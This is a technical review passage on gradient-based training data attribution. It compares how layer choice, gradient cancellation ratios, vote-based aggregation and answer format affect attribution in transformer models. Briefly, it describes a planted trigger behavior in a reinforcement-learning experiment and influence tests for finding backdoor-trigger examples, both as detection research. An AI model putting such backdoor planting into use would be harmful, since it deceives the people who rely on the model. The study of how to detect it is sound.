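Vitel and Chhabra use only the order of the scores, not their size. Their Rank method orders the training examples separately for every layer and validation example, then adds up the positions. Their Vote method gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. Both are designed to find harmful training data, and both ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

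Here are the scores of four training examples in three layers, for one validation example. Each training example's rank within the layer is in parentheses, where 1 is the most harmful.

| Training example | Embedding layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Sum of scores | Sum of positions | Votes, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 (1) | −0.4 (1) | 6 (4) | 5.3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.1 (3) | 0.3 (4) | −8 (1) | −7.6 | 8 | 2 |
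| C | 0.2 (4) | 0.1 (3) | 2 (3) | 2.3 | 10 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 (2) | −0.2 (2) | −3 (2) | −3.3 | 6 | 3 |

Summing the scores makes B the most harmful example and A the most helpful, because the last layer determines the sum. Rank ties A and D. Vote puts A first because coming last in one layer counts against A no more than coming third would.

On Mistral, switching from averaged scores to Vote raised last-layer TracIn from 12th to first among all combinations of score and layer, tied with the top-10 version of TracIn-WE. On RoBERTa-Large, the same switch raised it from 10th to second. Vote also helped DataInf on Mistral, where scores from the first quarter of the blocks reached a win rate of 0.84. But it made cosine scores worse.

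Last-layer TracIn uses only one layer, so better balance between layers can't explain its recovery. The gain must come from how Vote combines the validation examples. A mislabeled example has a large gradient, so in a two-class task it looks very helpful for validation examples that share its wrong label and very harmful for the others. These scores cancel out when averaged. Vote counts only the most harmful scores, so the mislabeled example gets votes from about half of the validation examples.

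This would also explain why voting hurts the cosine. A mislabeled example's large gradient pushes it to the bottom of many lists, and the cosine removes the effect of gradient size. If so, Vote works partly by using gradient size. Its success in filtering a data set is also weak evidence that it would help explain a single output. With one query and one layer, Rank gives the same order as the original scores, and Vote only adds ties.

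The number of votes, k, also matters. In the main experiments, k equaled the number of training examples to be removed, up to 1,350. When Vitel and Chhabra varied k on Qwen, TracIn and DataInf found the most mislabeled examples with k between 10 and 50, while the cosine did best with larger values.

### Learning a weight for each layer

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn the layer weights cₗ from data. In practice, each layer or weight matrix gets one weight, which can't be negative. No one knows the true influence of each training example, so the method learns from its own rankings. For each query, it takes the k training examples with the highest scores, treats them as correct, and adjusts the weights to increase

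(average score of the top k) / (length of the vector of all scores)

It then finds the top k again with the new weights and repeats. The layers' separate scores don't change during this process, so learning the weights usually takes less than a minute.

The table shows how the learned weights changed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Model | Method | Original weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
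| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text | TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| | LoGra | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |

On the image classifier, TracIn with learned layer weights did better than TRAK without them and about as well as TRAK with them. On GPT-2, it still did much worse than every method that uses curvature, so layer weights didn't replace curvature rescaling there. The weights also improved EK-FAC, even though it already rescales each layer, which suggests that putting layers on a common scale doesn't make them equally informative.

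In a second test on GPT-2, Li and colleagues took one more training step on the 128 top-ranked texts for each query and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. Learned weights raised this increase from 4.66 to 5.60 percentage points for TracIn, but only from 7.77 to 7.88 for TRAK.

The most detailed results by layer are for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Gradients from two blocks in the second half of the network predicted the results of retraining much better than those from other blocks. Within the attention parts, gradients from the output matrices did better than those from the query, key and value matrices. The pattern was similar across data sets and attribution methods. However, Stable Diffusion has a different structure from a language model, so these results don't show which of a language model's layers to prefer.

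The best weights also depended on what the user wanted to explain. For generated pictures of new subjects, weights learned for subjects raised the share of correct training images in the top ten from 19% to 51%. The same weights lowered the share for artistic style from 62% to 31%. Different layers may therefore be best for different questions about the same output.

The training signal can favor a layer whose top-ranked example is not the true source. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they say that the weights inherit biases from the original method. Suppose one layer gives four training examples scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1. With k = 1, the objective is 1 for the first layer and 0.71 for the second, so it favors the first layer whether that layer's top example is the true source or an outlier that ranks first for every query. The gains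 in LDS are reassuring because LDS checks the scores independently, by retraining models.

### The case for keeping gradient size

Per-layer normalization may discard real information. For one small step of plain gradient descent, the weight of 400 in the raw dot product is correct, because a layer with larger gradients moves further and the test loss is more sensitive to that movement. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects, and object only to scores that depend almost entirely on gradient size.

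However, developers usually train language models with Adam. In the two-layer example, Adam moves both layers about equally far, but the test loss is 20 times as sensitive to movement in one of them. For one step, that layer should therefore get about 20 times the weight of the other, as in LESS. The raw dot product gives it more than that, and per-layer cosines give it less.

Another reply is that a layer with large gradients may add nearly the same amount to every score. That amount may correctly describe the effect of training, but it doesn't help find the source of an answer.

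Using learned layer weights more than doubled TracIn's LDS on ResNet-18 and raised it by nearly half on GPT-2. Since LDS is measured by retraining models, this is some evidence that the size of a layer's gradients does not by itself give it the right weight.

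## Whether gradient cancellation marks a layer to avoid

Yeh and colleagues argue that weights with large but opposing gradients barely move during training, so their share of an attribution score is mostly noise. They conclude that a layer with many such weights is a bad choice for attribution. To identify these layers, they use the cancellation ratio, which is the total size of the gradients divided by the distance the weights moved.

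### Balanced weights can still have influence

A weight that barely moved during training can still matter to attribution, which estimates what would change without a particular example. If the weight barely moved only because gradients from different examples cancelled out, removing one of those examples would make it move more.

The earlier toxicity model has one bias and is trained on 500 toxic comments and 500 non-toxic ones. If nothing else in the model changes, the best value for the bias is 0, and removing one toxic comment changes it to ln(499/500), or about −0.002. For a word that occurs in five toxic comments and five non-toxic ones, the best weight is also 0. Removing one of those toxic comments changes it to ln(4/5), or about −0.22, which is over 100 times as far.

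At the start of training, the bias and the word's weight both have an infinite cancellation ratio, and each adds 0.25 or −0.25 to the dot product with a test comment that contains the word. Yeh and colleagues are right that the dot product overstates the bias's importance, but the cancellation ratio doesn't distinguish the bias from the word's weight. The two weights differ in how many other examples counteract a change to them: 999 for the bias and nine for the word's weight. Curvature rescaling corrects for this effect directly.

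### The theorem and a counterexample

Vitel and Chhabra object for a different reason: weights with high cancellation can help separate bad training examples from good ones. Suppose that on one weight, a mislabeled example has a gradient of +1 and a clean example has a gradient of −1. The gradients sum to zero, so the cancellation ratio is infinite. But for a validation example with a gradient of +1, the mislabeled example scores +1 and the clean one scores −1, so the weight separates them.

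Their theorem compares scores from a weight θ, whose ratio is finite, with scores from both θ and a second weight ω, whose ratio approaches infinity. According to the theorem, there is a validation example for which adding ω widens the gap between the scores of the mislabeled example and the clean one.

The gap is an absolute distance, so it doesn't depend on which example scores higher. But someone filtering out bad data needs the mislabeled example to score lower, and in the case above it scores higher. Suppose we add a weight θ on which the mislabeled example has a gradient of −1 and the clean one has 0.5, giving θ a ratio of 1.5/0.5 = 3. The validation example's gradient on θ is 1.

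| Weights used | Validation gradient on ω | Mislabeled example | Clean example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ only | – | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| θ and ω | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| θ and ω | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| θ and ω | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |

In the second row, ω improves the scores. In the third, it narrows the gap and reverses the order. The last row also satisfies the theorem because the gap is wider than with θ alone, but the mislabeled example looks helpful and the clean one harmful.

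The proof assumes that on at least some validation examples, the gradients on θ and ω contribute to the gap with the same sign, so together they make it larger. This assumption is mild, but it has little to do with cancellation, since a weight with a low ratio could widen the gap in the same way.

The theorem therefore shows that a high ratio doesn't always make a weight harmful, but not that such weights usually help. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that adding ω sometimes narrows the gap, and in their conference slides they say only that high cancellation can improve separability.

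A better reason to expect opposing gradients to help find wrong labels is that how well a weight separates two examples depends on the difference between their gradients, even though the sum determines how far the weight moves. For gradients of a given size, the difference is largest when they have opposite signs. Suppose a two-class training set contains the same sentence twice, once with the right label and once with the wrong one, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. The two gradients are then exact opposites in every layer, so they cancel completely, but their opposite signs also distinguish the mislabeled copy from the correct one.

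### Ratios in three transformers

Vitel and Chhabra measured the ratio at a single checkpoint in three of the models from their label-noise experiments. They had frozen the embedding table, so its weights didn't move. Their finite ratios for the embeddings imply that they divided by the length of the summed gradients, not by the distance the weights moved. The smallest possible ratio is then 1, when all the gradients point the same way.

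| Model | Embedding | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 2.2 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

The embedding layer has the lowest ratio in every model, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. But the ratios don't generally rise toward the output. In RoBERTa they are nearly level after the embeddings, and in Llama they fall steadily from the first quarter of the blocks to the head. Mistral's head has the highest average, but its standard deviation is 19.5, almost as large as the average.

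The ratios also don't match the filtering results. Llama's head has a ratio almost as low as the embedding layer's, yet it had the lowest win rate with all three scores. The first quarter of Llama's blocks has the highest ratio in that model and was one of the best groups. In Mistral, the four groups of blocks have similar ratios but very different win rates.

### Cancellation inside a group of weights

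A single ratio for a layer can hide weights whose gradients cancel completely. Suppose a layer has two weights and the training set has two examples. The first weight's gradients are 1 and −1, so its ratio is infinite. The second weight's gradients are both 3, so its ratio is 1. Each example's gradient has length √10, or about 3.16, and the summed gradient has length 6. The layer's ratio is therefore 6.32/6, or about 1.05, which suggests that almost nothing cancels.

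Vitel and Chhabra found this pattern in the embedding layer, where some weights had infinite ratios in all three models although the layer's overall ratio was low. They note that the vectors of frequent tokens can collect large, opposing gradients, as the classification head does.

Sparse gradients explain why so many other embedding weights have low ratios. If a token occurs in only one training text, each weight in its vector gets a single gradient. Nothing can cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1. The median ratio for individual embedding weights was 1 in RoBERTa and Llama and 1.1 in Mistral. In the blocks, the medians ranged from 5.3 to 18.6.

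A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a weight is useful for attribution. A rare token's vector affects the scores of only the few training texts that contain it. Common tokens affect far more of the scores, and the gradients for their vectors have the most opportunity to cancel. The layer's average can therefore look good because of weights that don't affect most scores.

The ratio can also be high when nothing cancels, because a group's ratio depends on how its gradients spread across weights as well as on whether they oppose each other. Suppose 100 texts have no tokens in common, and each has a gradient of 1 on a different embedding weight. The lengths add up to 100, but the summed gradient has a Euclidean length of √100 = 10, so the group's ratio is 10 even though every individual ratio is 1. Measuring length by adding up absolute values would give a group ratio of 1.

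### Correlation with accuracy after filtering

If cancellation made attribution worse, higher cancellation ratios should go with lower accuracy after filtering. Vitel and Chhabra computed the rank correlation of the ratio with this accuracy, and with the noise detection rate, for five scores: DataInf, cosine, TracIn and the two versions of TracIn-WE. The table gives the range over the five scores for each way of combining validation examples.

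| Model | Combined by | Correlation of ratio with accuracy | Correlation of detection rate with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Average | −0.3 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| | Rank | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| | Vote | −0.4 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Average | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| | Rank | −0.2 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| | Vote | −0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Average | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
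| | Rank | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| | Vote | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The ratio is a poor predictor of accuracy in all three models. The most negative correlations, −0.3 and −0.4, come from TracIn-WE on RoBERTa. But TracIn-WE uses only the embedding layer, so these correlations can't show that layers with lower ratios work better. For the three scores that cover several layers, the correlations range from −0.1 to 0.3. If anything, higher ratios went with slightly higher accuracy on RoBERTa.

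The detection rate does much better, but it has the advantage of using the scores themselves and the knowledge of which labels are wrong, while the cancellation ratio uses neither. If the correlations pool the tasks, part of the detection rate's success could also come from differences in difficulty between tasks. RoBERTa reached about 94% accuracy on one sentiment task but usually only 60% to 68% on a small inference task, where the scores were also worst at separating wrong labels from right ones.

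### How Yeh and colleagues could reply

Yeh and colleagues could reply that their claim was about explaining individual predictions. The case deletion test measures the change in one prediction, while the label-noise filtering test measures accuracy on a test set. Vitel and Chhabra themselves limit part of their conclusion to filtering large numbers of examples.

Averaging the scores over 500 validation examples could also remove much of the noise that worried Yeh and colleagues. The average score is the dot product of the training gradient with the average validation gradient. In the toxicity model, if half of the validation comments are toxic, the validation gradients for the bias average to zero, so the bias contributes nothing to the average score. A weight can therefore add a lot of noise to individual explanations without affecting the averaged ranking.

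This reply applies less to the results with Rank and Vote, which rank the training examples separately for each validation example. With these methods, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was still no lower than −0.1 for scores that cover several layers. But both methods then combine the rankings from many validation examples, so their results don't measure how well a score explains a single prediction either.

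The two studies also measured different ratios. Yeh and colleagues added up gradient sizes and distances over several checkpoints, while Vitel and Chhabra used only the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For example, a weight might have gradients of 1 and 1 on two examples early in training and move a distance of 2. Later, its gradients are 0.1 and −0.1, and it stops moving. With a learning rate of 1, the ratio over both checkpoints is 2.2/2 = 1.1, but the ratio at the later checkpoint alone is infinite. A weight that has finished learning something useful can therefore have the same ratio as one that never learned anything. At an exact minimum of the training loss, each trained weight's gradients add up to zero across the training examples, so every layer would have an infinite ratio unless its gradients were all zero.

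Vitel and Chhabra say they used one checkpoint because adding up the gradients throughout training would mean processing one example at a time, which takes too much compute. But the formula Yeh and colleagues used requires gradients only at saved checkpoints, and they chose three to five from before the loss leveled off. Vitel and Chhabra could therefore have replicated that work more closely.

The original claim was also about fully trained classifiers, not LoRA fine-tuning. Vitel and Chhabra's results are good evidence against using the ratio to choose layers in their setting, but they don't directly refute that claim.

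### Evidence from the news classifier

In the news classifier of Yeh and colleagues, layers with lower ratios generally did better. The first layer had the lowest ratio, followed by the second, the last, and the third. The layers rank in the same order, from best to worst, on deletion scores for proponents. For opponents, the third layer did better than the last despite its higher ratio.

Depth predicts the results as well as the ratio does. Ordering the layers from first to last matches the opponent scores exactly and gets one pair wrong for proponents. With only four layers in one small network, we can't separate the ratio's effect from the effects of other properties that change with depth. For example, Yeh and colleagues also suggest that a classifier's final activations discard too much information about the text, which would explain the last layer's poor scores without any cancellation.

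The improvement from leaving out the biases is better evidence, because that experiment changed which weights the score used while keeping the model the same. But the biases had very large gradients as well as a high cancellation ratio, so leaving them out may have helped by removing a few parameters that dominated the dot product. Large gradients also raise the cancellation ratio, so it isn't clear from this experiment whether cancellation or gradient size explains the improvement.

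No other published study appears to have tested whether the ratio predicts which weights to leave out. One test would be to drop the weights with the highest ratios in a single layer and compare the result with dropping the same number of weights with the largest gradients. If cancellation itself is harmful, dropping the high-ratio weights should improve the case deletion scores more.

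## Why tests of layer choice disagree

Yeh and colleagues judged layers by how much one prediction changed when they deleted training examples and retrained the model, and the word embedding layer did best. Vitel and Chhabra judged layers by the accuracy of a model retrained without suspected wrong labels, and blocks usually did best. Other studies test whether a score finds a document that states a fact, or whether it predicts the outputs of retrained models. A layer can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and both results can be correct. The studies also trained different weights, so training examples could influence the models through different layers.

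Some of the disagreement comes from using different influence scores. With the plain dot product, Vitel and Chhabra found that accuracy after filtering tends to fall from the embedding layer toward the classification head, roughly as Yeh and colleagues would predict, although in Llama and Mistral the first quarter of the blocks beat the embeddings. But much of the evidence for using the blocks comes from DataInf and cosine similarity, while Yeh and colleagues compared layers using only TracIn.

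Different layers' gradients also give high scores to different training examples. Vitel and Chhabra found that TracIn scores from neighboring layers correlate strongly, but scores from early, middle and late layers correlate only weakly with each other. A test that favors one kind of example can therefore make one part of the model look better.

### What each test rewards

| Test | What a good score must do | Layers the test may favor |
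|---|---|---|
| Case deletion | Put the examples that matter most to one prediction at the top | Word embedding layer |
| Label-noise filtering | Separate wrong labels from right ones, on average over many validation examples | Blocks that represent the task's classes |
| Fact retrieval | Rank a text that states the fact above texts that don't | Word embedding layer and output matrix |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Predict outputs after training on random halves of the data | All trained layers together |

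The last column is inference from how the tests work. No published study appears to have run all four tests on the same layers of the same model.

The deletion test removes the top-ranked examples as a group. Suppose 50 toxic comments contain the same rare insult. Deleting one barely matters because the model still learns the word from the other 49, but deleting all 50 can change its prediction for a test comment with that insult. A ranking based on shared words tends to put all 50 at the top, which would partly explain why the embedding layer did so well.

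The LDS also depends on the many examples with small effects. Suppose one example changes a prediction by 3 points, 100 others raise it by 1 point each, and another 100 lower it by 1 point each. Layer P gives the first example the correct score and all the others zero. Layer Q gives the first example zero and all the others their correct scores. Deleting the top-ranked example changes the prediction by 3 points with layer P's ranking and by 1 point with layer Q's.

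When models are trained on random halves of the data, however, the 200 small effects cause almost all the variation in their outputs. If the effects simply add up, layer P's predictions have a correlation of about 0.21 with the actual outputs and layer Q's about 0.98, so layer Q scores higher on the LDS even though layer P scores higher on the deletion test. Since each training example can have small effects through every trained layer, tests like the LDS probably favor scores that use all of those layers. Park and colleagues' results with TRAK are consistent with this, but they compared the full gradient only with the last layer's.

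Label-noise filtering averages each score over hundreds of validation examples, so a layer's gradients only have to show whether a training label makes the model worse at the task in general, not how it affects a particular validation example. This should favor layers in which texts of the same class have similar activations regardless of wording. Embedding gradients, by contrast, connect two texts only through the tokens they share, which are often common words.

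Accuracy after filtering also depends on more than finding wrong labels. Vitel and Chhabra found that on CoLA, a test of grammar judgments, RoBERTa sometimes did better when influence-based filtering left in some wrong labels than when filtering was perfect.

Another way to look for wrong labels is to rank examples by their influence on themselves, as Pruthi and colleagues did. At one checkpoint, the plain dot product gives

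score(z, z) = g(z) · g(z) = ‖g(z)‖²

This is the squared length of the gradient, so the ranking ignores its direction. A layer can do well on this test simply because badly fitted examples have long gradients there. Yeh and colleagues prefer case deletion because it is closer to what influence means.

In fact-retrieval tests, a document counts as correct if it states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it. This favors layers whose gradients depend on particular words, which may explain why the embedding layer did best on the benchmark of encyclopedia facts. The output matrix could have a similar advantage when the query and the source contain the same answer. Retraining can give a different result. In one experiment, removing the sentences that TRAK ranked highest damaged the model's knowledge more than removing the sentences labeled as correct did.

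### Gradients on weights that never moved

In their label-noise experiments, Vitel and Chhabra trained only the LoRA matrices and the classification head. They froze the word embeddings but still computed gradients on them. The experiments therefore compared the trained blocks and head with an embedding table through which no fine-tuning example could change the model, however large its gradients there.

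The embedding score can still measure similarity between texts, which is probably why it did fairly well in several of the comparisons.

It isn't clear whether freezing the embedding table helped or hurt the embedding layer's results. If the table had been trainable, some of the influence would have passed through it, and its gradients would have measured that part directly. But in the test with little word overlap, Yeh and colleagues got useful rankings from embedding gradients only when they froze the table. Repeating the label-noise comparison with a trainable table would show which effect it had. Until then, the results are good evidence about LoRA fine-tuning with frozen embeddings, which is a common setup, and weaker evidence about models in which every layer is trained.

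### LoRA, full fine-tuning and pretraining

LoRA also changes what a gradient from a block measures. It replaces a weight matrix W with W₀ + BA, where W₀ is frozen and B and A are small trainable matrices. If G is the gradient on the whole matrix, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

gradient on B = G Aᵀ

gradient on A = Bᵀ G

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at the first step the gradient on A is zero and the gradient on B is a random projection of G. Later, the gradient on A contains only the parts of G that line up with the directions B has learned. This may be one reason Vitel and Chhabra found wrong labels most reliably with the B matrices, especially if their checkpoint came early in training. It doesn't explain why the B matrices on the value projections did better than those on the query projections.

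LoRA also confines learning to a small part of the model. Vitel and Chhabra trained 1.5 million of RoBERTa-Large's 355 million parameters. In full fine-tuning, the feed-forward parts and the embeddings could learn some of what the attention matrices had to learn under LoRA, so the best block in a LoRA-tuned model may not be the best after full fine-tuning. Yeh and colleagues generally trained the whole model, so their results don't have this limitation.

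The best choice of layers may also be different for pretraining. A model that starts from random weights has to learn a vector for every token, so more of a document's influence may pass through the embedding table and the output matrix than in fine-tuning, where those vectors are already trained. This is plausible but untested. TrackStar found useful pretraining documents using only the blocks, so the vocabulary matrices aren't essential, but how much they would have added is unknown.

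The type of model matters most for the last layer. Poor results from classification heads are weak evidence against using a text generator's output matrix, because the errors at a generator's output are much more detailed. The embedding layer differs less between classifiers and text generators, except when a generator uses the same matrix for input and output.

### Answer format

The format of an answer can affect gradient similarity more than the subject of the question. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting questions from five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of code. They put each benchmark into seven answer formats of three classes:

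| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Judgment | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a format for labeled data |

They took 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 data sets and computed gradients for the answer only, in every layer except the embedding and output tables. To compare two data sets, they averaged the cosine between gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each set.

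Some data sets have more varied gradients than others, which lowers their average cosine with everything else. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the average cosines within each data set:

adjusted cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) · c(B, B))

For example, if the average cosine is 0.1 within each data set and 0.04 between them, the adjusted cosine is 0.4. The measured value was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same class of format, and close to zero for the same benchmark in different classes. Pairs that shared neither averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

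The result held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining, between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and after each later stage of training. The stage of training is therefore unlikely to explain why gradients reflect content in some studies and form in others.

Leaving out the vocabulary tables' gradients doesn't remove the influence of surface form, probably because the error passes back through the output matrix before it reaches the blocks. If the answer is an option letter, the error is mostly about which letter to choose, and every block's gradient comes from that error. The blocks also produce the format, so their activations probably reflect it too.

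An adjusted cosine of 0.4 compares the average directions of two data sets, so individual examples can still be almost perpendicular. The near-zero result also averages 4,096 pairs of examples, and at most 64 of them contain the same question in two formats. If those 64 pairs had a cosine of 0.1 and all the others had zero, the average would be 0.0016. The experiment is strong evidence that gradients don't group by task across formats, but weak evidence on whether a gradient can match a question to a reworded copy.

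For three benchmarks, Kim and colleagues then compared each format's share of the training data LESS had selected with its share of the pool. Each selection contained 13,533 examples, or 5% of the pool. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of pool | Times more common in selection | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
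| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3.3% |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | 7.7% |
| TyDiQA, questions in many languages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

LESS favored each target's format, but option letters made up only about 3% of the data it chose for MMLU. Long answers made up about 68% of the pool and about 14% of that selection, so the larger shift was toward brief or structured answers in general. The format labels are approximate, since the rules that assigned them matched a human's labels on 27 of 30 examples.

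Kim and colleagues acknowledge that choosing data in the right format can improve benchmark scores, but they object to interpreting high gradient similarity as evidence that two examples need the same skill. Their objection matters for tests in which a training example counts as correct if it belongs to the query's category, such as Vitel and Chhabra's text generation tests. If each category has its own format, a layer can pass such a test even if its gradients match examples only by format.

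These measurements combine all the blocks, so they don't show which blocks format affects most. Gu and colleagues found that selections from one middle block changed less with rewording than selections from all layers, but their rewordings were much smaller changes than replacing an option letter with JSON. Computing the adjusted cosine separately in each block would test whether middle blocks depend less on form.

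### Random removal and word overlap

Removing random examples shows how much of an effect comes from retraining on less data. In the label-noise experiments on Llama, no layer group beat random removal, but without this control the best blocks would have seemed successful.

Comparing gradients with a word-overlap score helps show whether they add anything to a text search. For case deletion, Yeh and colleagues combined word overlap with the model's error. For label-noise filtering, a simple version would average each training text's word similarity to the validation texts, counting the similarity as negative when the labels differ. If embedding gradients do no better than such a score, there is little reason to compute them.

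The word-overlap baseline is a fair comparison only if the text is free of repeated templates. Schoenegger and Roth inspected training examples that different methods scored as similar, and found that the keyword search BM25 often matched repeated instructions and persona descriptions. A word-overlap score might therefore do badly on instruction data because of templates, even if the remaining words were informative. Gradient methods also often matched structure, such as whether an answer split a problem into steps or contained only a block of code.

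### Ranking by gradient length alone

Another control ranks training examples by the length of their gradients, ignoring the query. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used this control to test attribution in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Ten supervised examples started the behavior, and bonus rewards for some early responses then strengthened it. A good attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus.

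In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rewarded responses. The behavior became less frequent by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect, so the rewarded responses were a cause of the behavior.

The scores below are the share of correct responses among those ranked highest, in three runs of the main experiment.

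| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All the attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance, but so did gradient length, which beat them in two of the three runs. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and makes no update if they all get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients. Among steps that updated the model, every method was close to chance, because all the responses in a step shared a single gradient.

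That cause is specific to this kind of reinforcement learning, but large gradients also distort rankings in supervised models. Studies of layer choice should therefore rank examples by gradient length alone, separately for each layer. If this ranking does as well as the full score, the layer's gradient directions haven't added anything. Vitel and Chhabra's classification head is an obvious case to check, because its scores became useful only when they were computed by counting votes, and voting may work partly through gradient size.

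Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response in a new set, and controlled for how likely the model was to write each one. Gradient direction then separated responses with the planted word from those without it in two of the three runs. Gradient length also separated them in two runs, but not the same two. When the model from the second run generated another set of responses, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. A small difference between layers in a single run would be just as unreliable, which is why Vitel and Chhabra's use of ten random seeds strengthens their study.

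### Checking which parameters a score covers

An early version of Nautiyal's code saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, though its output looked like a compressed version of the whole gradient. The embedding table came first and has 1,536 entries per row, so the code saved about 43 of its rows and nothing from the rest of the model. Those rows didn't include the planted word's tokens.

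This mistake would be easy to miss because the scores would not all have been zero. The model has tied embeddings, so the output side gives every row of the embedding matrix a gradient, including rows for tokens that don't occur in the text. The corrected code adds each entry of the gradient, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 totals, which approximately preserves dot products between whole-model gradients.

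How a researcher builds the query can also matter. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word in real responses with two queries. When the query also used the word as it appeared in real responses, the cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 in the three runs. When the query placed the word at the start of an invented reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. A researcher who used only the invented reply might blame the layers for a problem with the query.

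### Influence functions on large language models

Some failures may have little to do with layer choice. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence methods on LoRA-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters. The methods had to identify harmful training data, match a test example to training examples of the same class, and find examples containing a backdoor trigger, a hidden phrase that changes a model's behavior. The tests measured how often the top-ranked example was correct and how many of the top c examples were correct, where c is the number of training examples in one category.

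Plain gradient similarity, DataInf and LiSSA (which estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian through repeated updates) all performed poorly, according to Vitel and Chhabra's summary. The suggested reasons were errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a weak relationship between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behavior.

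Vitel and Chhabra point out that these tests averaged scores over all layers, and argue that choosing layers better could improve the results. This is plausible where one layer's gradients dominate. But if changes in parameters predict changes in behavior poorly, the problem could affect every layer. Vitel and Chhabra's results on Llama are another reason for caution.

### Agreement between methods

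Two methods can also score similarly on benchmarks but rank the training data very differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five data sets and scored 1,000 documents in each case. Rankings from gradients and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

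They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. Among methods that used different kinds, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

Schoenegger and Roth report a negligible rank correlation between plain gradient similarity and Hessian-adjusted scores, but high accuracy on pairs. They conclude that methods can agree about individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking, and suggest that this explains why benchmark results are similar.

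Another explanation is that the two methods agree for some test examples and give mostly opposite rankings for others. The prediction rule uses only the difference between two scores and has no constant term, so for each test example it can only follow the other method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still close to zero, positive and negative correlations are probably cancelling out. Where the correlation is negative, many of one method's proponents would be the other's opponents, even though both methods used gradients from the same layers.
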